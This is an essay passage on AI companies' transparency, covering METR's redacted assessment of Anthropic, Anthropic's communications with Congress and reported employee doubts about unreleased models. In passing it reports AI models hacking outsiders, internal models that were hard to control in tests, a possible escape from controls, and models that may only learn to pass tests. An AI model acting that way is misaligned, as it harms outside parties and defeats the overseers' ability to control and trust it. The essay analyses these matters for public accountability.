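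According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Readers therefore could not check METR's estimate. The company said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and defended them on similar grounds.

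Anthropic has a better reason for secrecy than most companies, because if rapid AI progress is dangerous, publishing a recipe for it could endanger everyone. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. Readers who doubt the company's motives can still accept the redactions if someone independent has seen the evidence and is free to describe what is missing.

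METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Earlier in the year, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR had needed only one sentence to tell readers that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. Readers who compare the two statements know that they can rely on the spring study's published evidence, and that for the November findings they are mostly relying on METR.

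Suppose the owner of the columnist's dam let an independent engineer read the whole maintenance file, and she then announced that the dam would probably hold this year, but that the owner had made her black out most of the photographs she had relied on. The neighbours would be much better off than with the column about clean inspections, because they would know that some evidence had been withheld from them and who had seen it. But they would have to trust one engineer's judgement of that evidence.

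Trusting an engineer who certifies a dam is reasonable if engineers have agreed methods for judging dams. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI has no equivalent, because researchers have no settled way of measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the tests. She concludes that safety standards cannot rest on judgements whose basis nobody else can examine. Her argument implies that confidentiality harms the public more in AI than in a mature field, where a short certificate can replace the evidence.

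### What Anthropic told Congress

Two of the company's communications with Congress raise the same problems as Ball's remarks. In one letter, Anthropic wrote that incidents in which its model Claude had hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, rather than as evidence that the model had "misaligned goals". It later retreated from this letter, according to a list of complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reprints Amodei's reply and summarizes it as accepting that the letter "could have been handled better". An explanation from the company that built the model implies that the company has investigated the causes and has good grounds for its view. If its staff were still unsure, legislators needed to know that.

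The other case involved a draft bill that Anthropic shared privately with a few congressional offices. After it leaked, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, wrote that the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. He said the company had not yet worked out how to legislate some newer ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay calling on the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that when a company circulates a bill, people assume it is asking for what the bill contains.

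Amodei's wish for a slowdown was public, so leaving it out of the bill did not conceal it. But an aide who read only the draft could reasonably have thought it contained everything Anthropic considered necessary. Soares would say the company had asked for too little to be believed. A covering note calling the draft a first step and listing what it left out would have answered most of the complaint about honesty, though not Mowshowitz's complaint that the terms were bad.

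Amodei also listed for Calvin safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons. He was answering the suspicion that also troubled Moreno and the security expert. An expensive safeguard is stronger evidence that a company's leaders believe their warnings than a warning that costs the company nothing.

### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

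In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reports that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. She drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that these models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

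An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed work on a recent model to improve security.

These answers contain no denial of the employees' doubts and no indication of how widespread they are. Mills's evidence does not show how widespread they are either. People who talk to a reporter about safety are probably more worried than their colleagues, and the two dozen sources, some of whom may not be employees, could reflect the views of a large or small share of the researchers.

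It is also hard to find a public statement that the silence made misleading. Leaders at both companies have warned about the risks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that the pace was becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". Someone who had read these remarks would not have thought that insiders were calm. A launch announcement that describes a released model as safe does not cover a stronger one that the company has kept back, so leaving out the stronger model is a pure omission.

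Mills attributes some of the industry's most serious incidents to unreleased models, including an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The public is therefore exposed to systems it cannot see, and the doubts of the people who work on those systems could affect how voters and legislators act. If a company assured the public that its internal models were under control but left out widespread doubts among its own safety researchers, it would be like claiming that a practice is lawful against its lawyers' advice. Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, investors could also sue over such a half-truth.

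Security and confidentiality justify much less silence here than they did with METR. A company has good reason not to publish how a model escaped its controls, and employees may have promised to keep technical secrets. But knowing that researchers disagree about whether a model is safe would not help a rival build one. A company could anonymously survey the staff who test the strongest models and publish how many replied and what share thought release would be safe. This would inform the public of any disagreement without revealing how the models work.
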